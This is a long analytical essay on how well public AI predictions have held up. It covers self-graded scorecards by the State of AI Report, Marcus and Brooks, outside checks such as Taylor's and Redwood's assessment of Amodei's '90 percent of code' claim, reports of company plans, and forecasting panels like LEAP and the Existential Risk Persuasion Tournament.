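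If we regrade those six hits as partials, the election partial as a miss and the Nvidia partial as a hit, the record becomes 28 hits, 17 partials and 24 misses. The hit rate falls from 48% to 41%, and the score with half credit for partials falls from 57% to 53%. A harsher grader who counted those six hits as misses would get a half-credit score of 49%. Generous grading therefore added several points to the score but doesn't account for most of it.

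Easy predictions that things would stay much the same don't explain the hit rate either. By a rough count, only four of the 69 were of this kind. One of them, that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, was very safe, since the leader, Waymo, drove only 1.45 million. Three of the four were hits and one was a partial hit, and without them the hit rate is still 46%.

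Vague wording is a bigger problem. The authors counted their 2022 prediction of $100 million for "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" (those working on making AI systems do what people intend) as correct because Anthropic had raised money. Anthropic does safety research, but it also builds and sells AI models, and a year earlier they had predicted that it would become a "third pole of AGI research". One of their nine predictions for the coming year is, in full, "AGI 2027". The scorecard doesn't define AGI, so the authors could grade this prediction almost any way they like a year from now.

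Some of their successes are impressive however they are graded. In October 2024 they predicted that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, and DeepSeek-R1 did so within three months. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) lists this as their best call by difficulty, and their best by consequence as the 2020 prediction that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, would take over computer vision. The hit rate gives each of these the same weight as the prediction about 15 million miles.

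### Marcus and the inversion test

Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, writes a newsletter that had 50,000 subscribers at the start of 2025. In March 2024 he posted seven short predictions about AI. At the end of the year he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December but not released.

Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described 2024 better. He then gave each prediction a score between 0 and 1.

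| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's opposite | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies don't need to keep cutting prices | 1 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over competitors) | A leading company can make a lot of money without worrying much about competitors | 0.8 |
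| No robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that models make up) | None given | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Adoption close to zero, or among the fastest in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Very low or very high returns, split among very few or very many companies | 0.1 |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought that 4 would also be reasonable, and that 5 would be a stretch.

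The inversion test is useful because it makes a reader work out what a prediction rules out. Little would contradict a prediction of "modest adoption", even though it sounds definite. Habryka remarked that if AI's spread didn't count as more than modest, he couldn't think of a technology whose spread would. The test also shows how giving a range can hurt a forecaster. Habryka counted more than 20 models at the level of GPT-4, so Marcus would have been right if he had said "at least seven".

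But the result depends on how the critic words the opposite of a prediction and what he counts as evidence. Habryka counted reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, as a massive advance. Marcus replied that nearly everyone had expected GPT-5 soon, that he had named it as his yardstick, and that it had not appeared. He had a point, because another participant in the discussion found that in January 2024 an online forecast gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of appearing before 2025. Marcus had disagreed with the forecasters and was right, though the words "or disappointing" in his prediction would have let him claim success even if GPT-5 had come out.

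The other two disputes were over definitions. Habryka counted companies' attempts to use AI as adoption, and Marcus objected that trying something out is not adopting it. It was also impossible to judge by the end of the same year whether adoption was "lasting". On profits, Habryka included Nvidia, which sells the chips, while Marcus meant the companies that build the models. Giving Marcus half credit for the massive advance, half for adoption and full credit for profits raises his total to 5.15. The gap between 7 and 3.25 is therefore mostly a disagreement about what a few words meant, which more facts could not have settled.

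### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and rated his confidence as high for 17, medium for six and low for two. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, which is good calibration if "high confidence" means about 90%.

Marcus's score is much weaker evidence of skill, because a forecaster who used the no-change baseline for everything would have scored about as well. In nine of the 17 predictions, Marcus said that something "will continue", including modest profits from AI models, light regulation in the US and lawsuits over copyright. In another five, he said that something wouldn't happen. He predicted no AGI and no humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*. He also predicted that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI, that less than 10% of the workforce would be replaced, and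 that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

The 17 predictions also overlap. Four of them say, respectively, that AI will remain unreliable, that it will still hallucinate, that it will still make reasoning mistakes, and that agents will be far from reliable. If one of these is true, the others probably are too, so together they provide much less evidence than four unrelated successes would. The students who scored pundits on the 2008 election had the same problem with Lindsey Graham's repeated predictions of a McCain victory.

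Easy predictions that something won't happen can still be worth making when influential people are claiming the opposite. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and someone who believed Marcus instead would have been better informed. Marcus also admitted errors in his earlier predictions. He wrote that he had overstated the disillusionment of 2024 and had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round.

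The count of 16 out of 17 leaves out his eight medium- and low-confidence predictions, where he took more risks. For example, he predicted that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025 and that neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, would become much more prominent. Getting these riskier predictions right would be better evidence of foresight than correctly predicting that AI models would keep hallucinating.

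An outside attempt to score Marcus had a similar problem. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used two AI models to score 2,218 claims from his newsletter and found that he did best on specific, technical criticisms. No person verified the scores. One reader in a Hacker News thread, shown on the site frontpage, complained that Marcus attaches indisputable claims, such as that language models make mistakes, to grand predictions that nobody can test.

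### Marcus's list for 2026 so far

Marcus's list for 2026 is shorter and has more predictions of change. By early October, his prediction that AI would be an issue in the midterm elections looked like his safest success. The State of AI Report describes opposition to data centres as a major campaign issue, and says candidates for governor and attorney general in Georgia faced scrutiny in debates over their connections to data-centre projects. The report's own prediction got only a partial grade for the same events because it also included an effect on the results, so Marcus will probably get the better grade for his easier claim.

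Marcus predicted that domestic humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product". In the middle of the year, Brooks (2026) wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the "homes" in such demonstrations were film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. This supports Marcus's prediction, but it isn't very independent evidence, because he cited Brooks when making it.

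Marcus has made a weaker and a stronger version of his prediction about Trump. In his newsletter, he wrote that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI because of a public backlash. In Politico Magazine, he wrote that Trump would have begun to do so by the end of 2026, as Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026* (2026) reports. There was little sign of it by early October. If it doesn't happen by the end of the year, the Politico version will be wrong, but the newsletter version can never be proven wrong because "may eventually" sets no deadline.

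Three other predictions would be hard to grade at any date:

- 2025 will be known as the year of the "peak bubble", though valuations "may go up before they fall". A rise in 2026 would fit this, and so would a fall.
- Work on world models (AI systems that learn how their surroundings behave) and on neurosymbolic AI will escalate. Marcus didn't say how to measure this.
- AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. Marcus doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but the State of AI Report's authors have since done so with "AGI 2027". The list doesn't define AGI, so each side could end up declaring victory.

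Finally, Marcus predicted that he would be less accurate than in the previous year, when he scored 16 out of 17. On such a short list, one mistake would be enough to make that prediction come true.

### Brooks and the "no earlier than" prediction

Rodney Brooks taught at MIT and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In most of them, he wrote that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In some he gave a year by which it would happen, and he marked a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He has kept the original wording and added comments beside it.

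Brooks (2026) concluded in his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. He had hoped to see a laboratory robot carry a package from a van to a front door by then, but nobody had shown one. He had also expected conversational systems with long-term memory to be in use by 2025. He marked himself wrong because, in his view, language models still lack a proper memory of past events. Someone who counts the memory features that companies have added to their chatbots might say he was right.

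Brooks's best-known success in AI was predicting that a generally agreed "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, based on research that had already been published. Large language models fit this well, since the main paper behind them came out in 2017. Brooks says he had no idea it would be language models. He got the date right, but an investor or a government could have learned very little from the prediction about what to prepare for.

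A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes too soon, so it is still correct if the event comes decades late or never happens. Only ten of the 43 entries in Brooks's three tables include a year by which he expected something to happen. In mid-2026 he graded seven predictions early because he thought their outcomes were no longer in doubt. Six were "no earlier than" predictions, and all six were correct. The seventh, that tourist flights to the edge of space would take off more than once a week by 2026, was wrong.

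The scores also don't show how large the errors were. Brooks predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and recalls that some people took offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He was more accurate than his critics and marks the prediction simply as correct, but he now thinks even his date was probably "wildly optimistic".

Driverless taxis are the most awkward case. Brooks predicted that no driverless service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo already sells such rides in several cities. Most people would say that Brooks was wrong by years. In 2025, however, he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take much longer but fall short of what the companies had promised. Waymo's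 cars have no driver, but remote workers advise them when they get stuck, and other workers go out to close doors passengers leave open.

This distinction is reasonable, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supported it. So many cars requested remote help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. But Brooks doesn't apply the distinction consistently. He had also predicted that 50 large American cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028. When he scored that prediction before its deadline, he agreed to count services with remote helpers because he expected to be right even if they were included. Under that looser definition, his prediction for 2032 has already failed.

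Brooks's caution was still valuable in 2018, when some company leaders were promising much faster progress. Readers who trusted his dates over theirs would have been closer to the truth on most of the subjects he covered. We can't measure how much closer, because Brooks and the company leaders didn't state their predictions in the same form or attach probabilities to them.

Brooks's omissions show how much a scorecard depends on the choice of predictions. In 2018 he almost predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided that he didn't understand the market well enough. He also made no prediction about how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, and was astonished when launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. Neither topic appears in his tables, so his results don't reflect his restraint about Bitcoin or his surprise about SpaceX.

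Brooks's future scorecards will be harder to check. In mid-2026 he retired the long tables, which had 19 predictions still open, and gave more prominence to five predictions for the decade to 2036. One is that the dexterity of robots that companies can deploy will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic.

### Publishing the verdicts

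The State of AI Report responds to the charge of generous grading by pointing out that it gives a reason for each verdict, so anyone who disagrees has the evidence to do so. This is a good but limited defence. The figures that count against the MaxViT verdict come from the report's own prediction and its explanation of the grade. Readers can see Brooks's inconsistency over taxis only because he kept his original wording and explained his changes. Marcus's count of 16 out of 17 is harder to check because he didn't say which prediction had failed.

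In *12 Predictions for 2026*, the investor Tunguz gave his predictions for the previous year 7.85 out of 10 and promised to publish the scoring the next day. A score like that requires credit in hundredths of a point, so readers need the breakdown to judge it.

Publishing the verdicts also means that readers have to find the doubtful ones themselves, which takes time and knowledge. Even when someone does, the official total stays the same unless the author agrees. Marcus called Habryka's critique "incredibly uncharitable", and their totals for seven predictions remained almost four points apart.

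During that exchange, another participant suggested that Marcus and one of his critics write predictions together for the following year and remove the ambiguities in advance. They would then have to agree on what "massive advance" or "adoption" meant before knowing which definition would favour them.

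## Public statements and news reports checked by others

Outside judges don't have the incentive to grade generously that people have when they score their own predictions. But they usually choose which predictions to check, and they often have to decide what those predictions meant.

### Jessica Taylor's yearly collection

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, has published a collection of public AI predictions every year since 2023. She finds many of them on the social network X and prefers specific claims about the near future. When she sees a prediction, she sets an email reminder for the date it comes due, as she explains in *2023 in AI predictions*. Once the date arrives, she quotes the prediction and gives a verdict of a few words, without a fixed scale or a second judge.

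Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* gives verdicts on 12 predictions about 2025. She marked one correct, one partly correct and ten false, though she softened four of the ten false verdicts. One prediction, marked "False, but close", was that an open model as good as OpenAI's o3 would run on a fairly modest machine by the third quarter. DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in the fourth. Others missed by much more. One person expected an AI to score 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but the highest score Taylor reports is 37.2%. Another wrote that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

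The only correct prediction was Marcus's, about the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Nine of the ten false predictions overestimated AI. The tenth was Taylor's own. In 2023 she thought language models would probably still fail at word puzzles that people find easy, and she admits that she underestimated them. She also expected the best model to solve fewer than four of eight grid puzzles by the end of 2024, but OpenAI's o1 solved seven.

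Taylor concludes that the predictions "mostly overestimate AI capabilities advances", but warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Her own sense of what is notable adds to this selection effect. When a reader complained that the 2023 collection favoured people who expect AGI soon, she replied that a long wait seemed like the default view to her, so predictions of one might not stand out. Her figure of one in 12 therefore describes people who make striking claims, and we can't apply it to AI commentators in general.

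Her verdicts also don't reflect how confident people were. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar reward. Taylor marks this false, just as she would if he had been certain. Under the Brier score, his penalty would be 0.36, compared with 1 if he had been certain.

Some of the predictions she collected for later years already look too cautious or about right. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites METR results of 12 hours for one of its models and at least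 16 for another. Schrittwieser was right by this measure, though it doesn't show that models can do a day's work reliably. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expected the same measure to double about every 170 days over roughly two years. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, which is faster than he expected.

### "90 percent of the code"

The best-known prediction in Taylor's 2025 list came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. On March 10, 2025, in answer to a question about jobs, he said that we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." The transcript is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*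 (2025).

The six months ended on September 10, 2025. Amodei said "I think" about the 90% and "may" about the rest, and he didn't say whose code he meant. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether it was secure, and that they would be more productive until AI could do those things too.

Press accounts left out some of this. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported the claim as 90% of "all the code produced". In a photo caption, it said AI would write all code within a year, dropping the "may".

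Nobody measured AI's share of all the world's code that September. The nearest independent estimate comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), which used a program trained to recognise AI-written functions (short blocks of code) in 80 million contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of American contributors' Python functions by December 2024. Large companies gave similar figures. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's figure at about 30% in April 2025, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). For the prediction to be true of all code, AI's share would have had to triple in well under a year.

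Amodei defended the claim by pointing to his own company, Anthropic. In September he said that its AI model, Claude, wrote "70, 80, 90 percent" of the code there, a range that reaches the predicted 90% only at its upper end. About a month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

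Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim a little over seven months after he made it, using private conversations with Anthropic employees and his public remarks. It applied the prediction to Anthropic alone, which Redwood considered the charitable reading. A company that writes a lot of routine code could hand more of it to AI and so may be a more generous choice, but Anthropic has easy access to its own product and good reason to use it.

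Redwood also distinguished merged code, which programmers have added to a codebase they share, from scripts that someone runs once and throws away. The answer depends on which code a reader counts:

| Meaning of "the code" | Best figure near the deadline | Had AI reached 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | About 30% of US Python functions on GitHub, nine months earlier | Almost certainly not |
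| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50%, a month after the deadline | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly |
| Merged code on particular Anthropic teams | About 90% on a minority of teams | Yes, on those teams |

The Anthropic figures are Redwood's estimates, based on private conversations that outsiders can't check. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a number either. In October 2025, Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming agent, Claude Code, said that it wrote "most code" but declined to give a percentage, saying the company was still working out how to measure it precisely (NPR, *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, 2025). Nolan reported that by late January 2026 Cherny was saying "pretty much 100%" for the whole company, while an Anthropic spokesperson said 70% to 90%.

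In June, Anthropic published a more careful figure: Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. According to a footnote, leaders had been saying 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools, not from people. Claude's true share may therefore have passed 90% by May, but Anthropic hadn't shown this 14 months after Amodei spoke. The published figure also doesn't confirm Redwood's guess that the prediction would take 9 to 15 months to come true.

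Other judges reached different verdicts. Taylor called the prediction "False in the relevant sense", because she doesn't think the number of lines is a relevant measure. The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude, which gave Amodei an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code. This answer deserves little weight because it is a chatbot's summary of industry surveys. John Gruber, a technology blogger, had saved the quotation for a year, hoping to laugh at it. But in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he decided that AI probably did write 90% of that day's lines of code, and that Amodei's only mistake was being "too facile". Gruber's verdict was also a guess, made six months after the deadline for the 90% prediction.

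Amodei himself said in early 2026 that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He called it a very weak criterion, and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He then listed a series of milestones:

- AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
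- AI writes all of them.
- AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos.
- AI does all of today's tasks.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He was right that the share of code AI writes is very different from how much it raises productivity. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In a METR study described by NPR, experienced programmers expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they used it. The study used early-2025 tools, so it may not describe programmers today, but it shows that a count of lines may reveal little about productivity. A reader who changed careers because of the prediction would have been misled even if AI had reached 90% on time.

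Redwood also tried to measure how wrong he was. If "three to six months" meant a best guess of four and a half months, he would have given roughly a 65% chance of the prediction coming true within six months. If the claim was about merged code, his Brier score would then be 0.42, which is poor but not disastrous. Someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25.

### Agents in the workforce

At the start of 2025, company leaders also made predictions about agents outside programming. Sam Altman said that agents "may" join the workforce that year. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* quoted the "may" but used "will" in its opening, much as the press had done with Amodei.

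Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, was less cautious, saying at the World Economic Forum in Davos that ChatGPT would go from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out online forms and booking restaurants. He later added "no question", according to The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025). Benioff spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called agents "the new digital workforce" in a speech covered by Fortune (2025).

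Cal Newport, a computer scientist who wrote the New Yorker article, reviewed these claims on his blog a year later. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he wrote, "None of that ended up happening." He argued that agents had become good at programming but that nothing comparable had appeared for other work. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to select from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who spoke of "overpredictions" in the industry and expected a decade of the agent instead of a year.

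Newport's conclusion seems right for most office work, but he treats several claims as one. Weil's claim was about whether ChatGPT could do certain errands, and a single failure, such as getting stuck on a menu, doesn't tell us how often it succeeds. Benioff's prediction of trillions of dollars had no deadline as Newport reports it, so it couldn't have failed by December.

Newport is also hard on Altman, whose hedged claim would have been true if only a few companies had changed. He counts Claude Code among the successes of "previous years" and so leaves it out of his assessment of 2025, but Anthropic launched it in February 2025, a month after Altman's post. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025. Anthropic warns that this increase overstates the gain in productivity, and an AI company is hardly typical. Still, if its engineers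 count, Altman's weak claim came true in programming, the one field where Newport agrees that agents work.

### Reports of what companies plan

The claims so far have been opinions about how quickly AI will improve or spread. News reports about a company's plans differ because the journalist may have inside information. For example, a reporter may have spoken to someone who has seen the launch date for OpenAI's next model, while a columnist can only estimate it from public signs, such as the gaps between earlier releases.

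Five reports from 2024 and 2025, by The Verge, Bloomberg and Reuters, illustrate how such claims can turn out. The reports have clear outcomes but are not a representative sample, so the share that proved correct doesn't measure the accuracy of reporting in general.

| Date | Reported plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI would release a model code-named Orion by December (The Verge) | Miss: OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in late February 2025 |
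| January 2025 | OpenAI would release Operator, an agent that could book travel, later that month (Bloomberg, relayed by Fortune) | Hit: OpenAI released it on January 23 |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek would release its R2 model by early May, or sooner (Reuters) | Miss: only an update to the older R1 appeared in May |
| May 2025 | OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, for about $3 billion (Bloomberg) | Miss: the deal collapsed in July |
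| July 2025 | OpenAI would release GPT-5 as early as August (The Verge) | Hit: OpenAI released it on August 7 |

Both accurate reports concerned releases only days or weeks away, when a company has usually finished the product and told its partners. The reported releases of Orion and R2 were more than two months away, and the Windsurf purchase still needed several parties to complete it. Reports about nearer plans are probably more reliable, but five cases are too few to establish this.

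A sixth report has no outcome to check. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was preparing to go public by selling its shares on a stock exchange. A forecaster could ask whether the shares will be trading by the end of November 2026, but the answer wouldn't settle whether Fortune was right, because a company can prepare to go public and then postpone it.

The Windsurf report has a similar problem. Bloomberg may have been right that the two companies had agreed on a sale, but readers who took this to mean that the sale would happen were wrong. A reported plan usually becomes an event only if the journalist describes it correctly and the company carries it out, so a good reporter can have a mediocre record as a forecaster. For example, if reporters describe 90% of plans correctly and companies carry out 70% of those, about 63% of the reported events will happen as described, plus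 a few that happen even though the reporter was wrong about the plan.

When a report about a company's plans turns out to be wrong, it's often impossible to tell afterwards why. The Verge reported that OpenAI would release its Orion model in December. Altman dismissed the report as fake news, and OpenAI said that it had no plans to release the model that year. The Verge's sources may have been mistaken, or OpenAI may have dropped the plan or considered a December release without settling on one. Consistent with the denial, the model did not come out that year, but it did exist and was released two months after the reported date.

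Publishing a plan can also change it. A company may delay a product because its plans leaked, or hurry it out before a competitor can respond, and news of a takeover can attract another bidder. Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, while Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI was still pending. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. There's no good evidence that this caused the deal to fail, but Windsurf lost some of its access to Claude over a sale that never took place.

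### Inside knowledge and an interest in the answer

Company leaders have better information than most reporters, since they know what their companies are about to release and can set the date. When Weil promised at Davos that ChatGPT would soon do things in the real world, OpenAI was within days of releasing Operator. He no doubt knew the product well, but that knowledge was less useful for predicting how well Operator would work on other companies' websites or how much work people would trust it with.

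Amodei's claim had the same weakness. He saw early how quickly his engineers were handing their work to Claude, which proved to be a real and important trend. But what he saw at Anthropic was a poor guide to code elsewhere. In January 2026, Anthropic's spokesperson put the company's figure at 70% to 90%. Nolan reported that many software companies were still giving much lower figures at the time, although her Microsoft figures dated from the previous April.

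Leaders can also help bring about what they predict. A chief executive who wants AI to write more of the company's code can urge engineers to use it. Redwood gives this as one reason to discount Anthropic's percentage, since some of Anthropic's staff may use Claude as much as possible to test it and learn how to use it. An Amazon engineer told NPR that managers there encouraged people to use AI even where there was no case for it. Amazon said it doesn't require anyone to use AI. If an employer raised the share of AI-written code this way, the prediction would come true without the benefits readers expected.

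All of the leaders quoted here were selling products that their predictions made more attractive. Amodei and Altman sell AI models, Benioff sells agents to businesses, and Huang sells chips. They may well believe their predictions, which could still be right, but this incentive makes their errors likely to lean towards faster progress and gives them less reason to correct a flattering misunderstanding. Redwood was more troubled by Amodei's "absolutely true" than by his original prediction, because he qualified that statement only when Benioff asked and did not clearly correct the record afterwards.

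Anthropic also has reasons to be accurate. Redwood points out that Anthropic's approach to the dangers of AI depends partly on the public trusting what the company says about its models. Anthropic has more incentive to be careful in a formal document, which colleagues check before publication, than in an interview. Redwood therefore gives much more credence to precise claims in Anthropic's technical reports than to Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks. Anthropic's figures for AI-written code are consistent with this. In conversation, its people said 90% or "pretty much 100%", but in writing the company reported more than 80%, defined what it had counted and explained the difference.

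## Expert and superforecaster panels on AI

Amodei and Altman chose what to predict and how loosely to word it. On a forecasting panel, the organisers write the questions, set the deadlines and usually offer money for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, has run two large panels that cover AI. It held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and has since scored some of the questions. Its monthly survey, LEAP, began in June 2025 and has produced few results so far.

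### How a recruited panel works

Murphy and colleagues wanted their panel to consist of the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. They listed about 4,000 highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. In total, 339 experts, including some recommended by other invitees, completed at least one of the first three surveys. For comparison, the team also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

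People who agree to join a panel may differ from those who don't. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources towards improving the world, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving some people's answers more weight than others', and the main results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If people who find AI exciting are more likely to join a panel about it, whatever their age or employer, their views will still be overrepresented.

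LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. It also offers prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward people for saying what they really believe. Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, or very roughly 8 and 16 minutes per question, not counting any research done away from the survey page. Columnists may well think about a prediction for longer, but they aren't paid according to whether it comes true.

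Panellists give a probability for an event that will either happen or not, and usually a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for a quantity such as a test score. They all see the same resolution criteria and recent figures, so they start from the same facts, but a wrong figure can mislead the whole panel. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, it gave the current share as 2%, from an early version of a research paper. The later version implied about 4.1%. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the figure they were given but a little over four times the later one. They might have forecast a higher share if they had seen the later figure.

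*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists this problem, known as anchoring, among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and sensitivity to how a question is framed. People can also misunderstand carefully worded questions. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in school lessons because so many people did.

Some panels let members compare reasons before settling on an answer. In the Delphi method, they do this anonymously over several rounds, so a famous or forceful member has less influence. LEAP's panellists answer separately, explain their reasoning in writing, and can compare their forecasts with others' once the organisers report the results.

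The organisers then usually take the median as the group's answer, because a single extreme forecast barely affects it. If five people predict test scores of 10%, 12%, 14%, 20% and 90%, the median is 14%, while the average is 29%. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median performs well compared with more elaborate ways of combining forecasts. But the median hides disagreement. A quarter of LEAP's experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Across all questions that allowed the comparison, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

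### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Its 172 questions covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some concerned the next few years and others the rest of the century.

The organisers hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute judgment, and the two groups would converge. Participants competed in teams for cash prizes, as Astral Codex Ten describes. They could also earn rewards for persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which accidentally swaps the sizes of the two groups.

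Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters didn't change each other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about the long-run dangers of AI.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had given with what AI achieved. Three of the four AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025.

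| Outcome reached | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These figures appear to be the probabilities forecasters gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50%, because results should be above her median about as often as below it. Both groups were well below that. The experts were too cautious, but they gave the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

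There were only four questions, and all of them depended on how quickly language models improved, so the results are better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

The timing also made the questions harder. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Unlike the forecasters in the IARPA tournament, they could not revise their forecasts while waiting for the outcomes, which took more than two and a half years in the case of the Olympiad. Commentators writing in October 2022 would have faced the same difficulty, so a fair comparison would use what they wrote then, not after trying ChatGPT.

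### Level over all 38 questions

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles and small enough to be due to chance.

The experts' advantage on AI didn't put them ahead overall, probably because they did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' had been $3.50. Facilities that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

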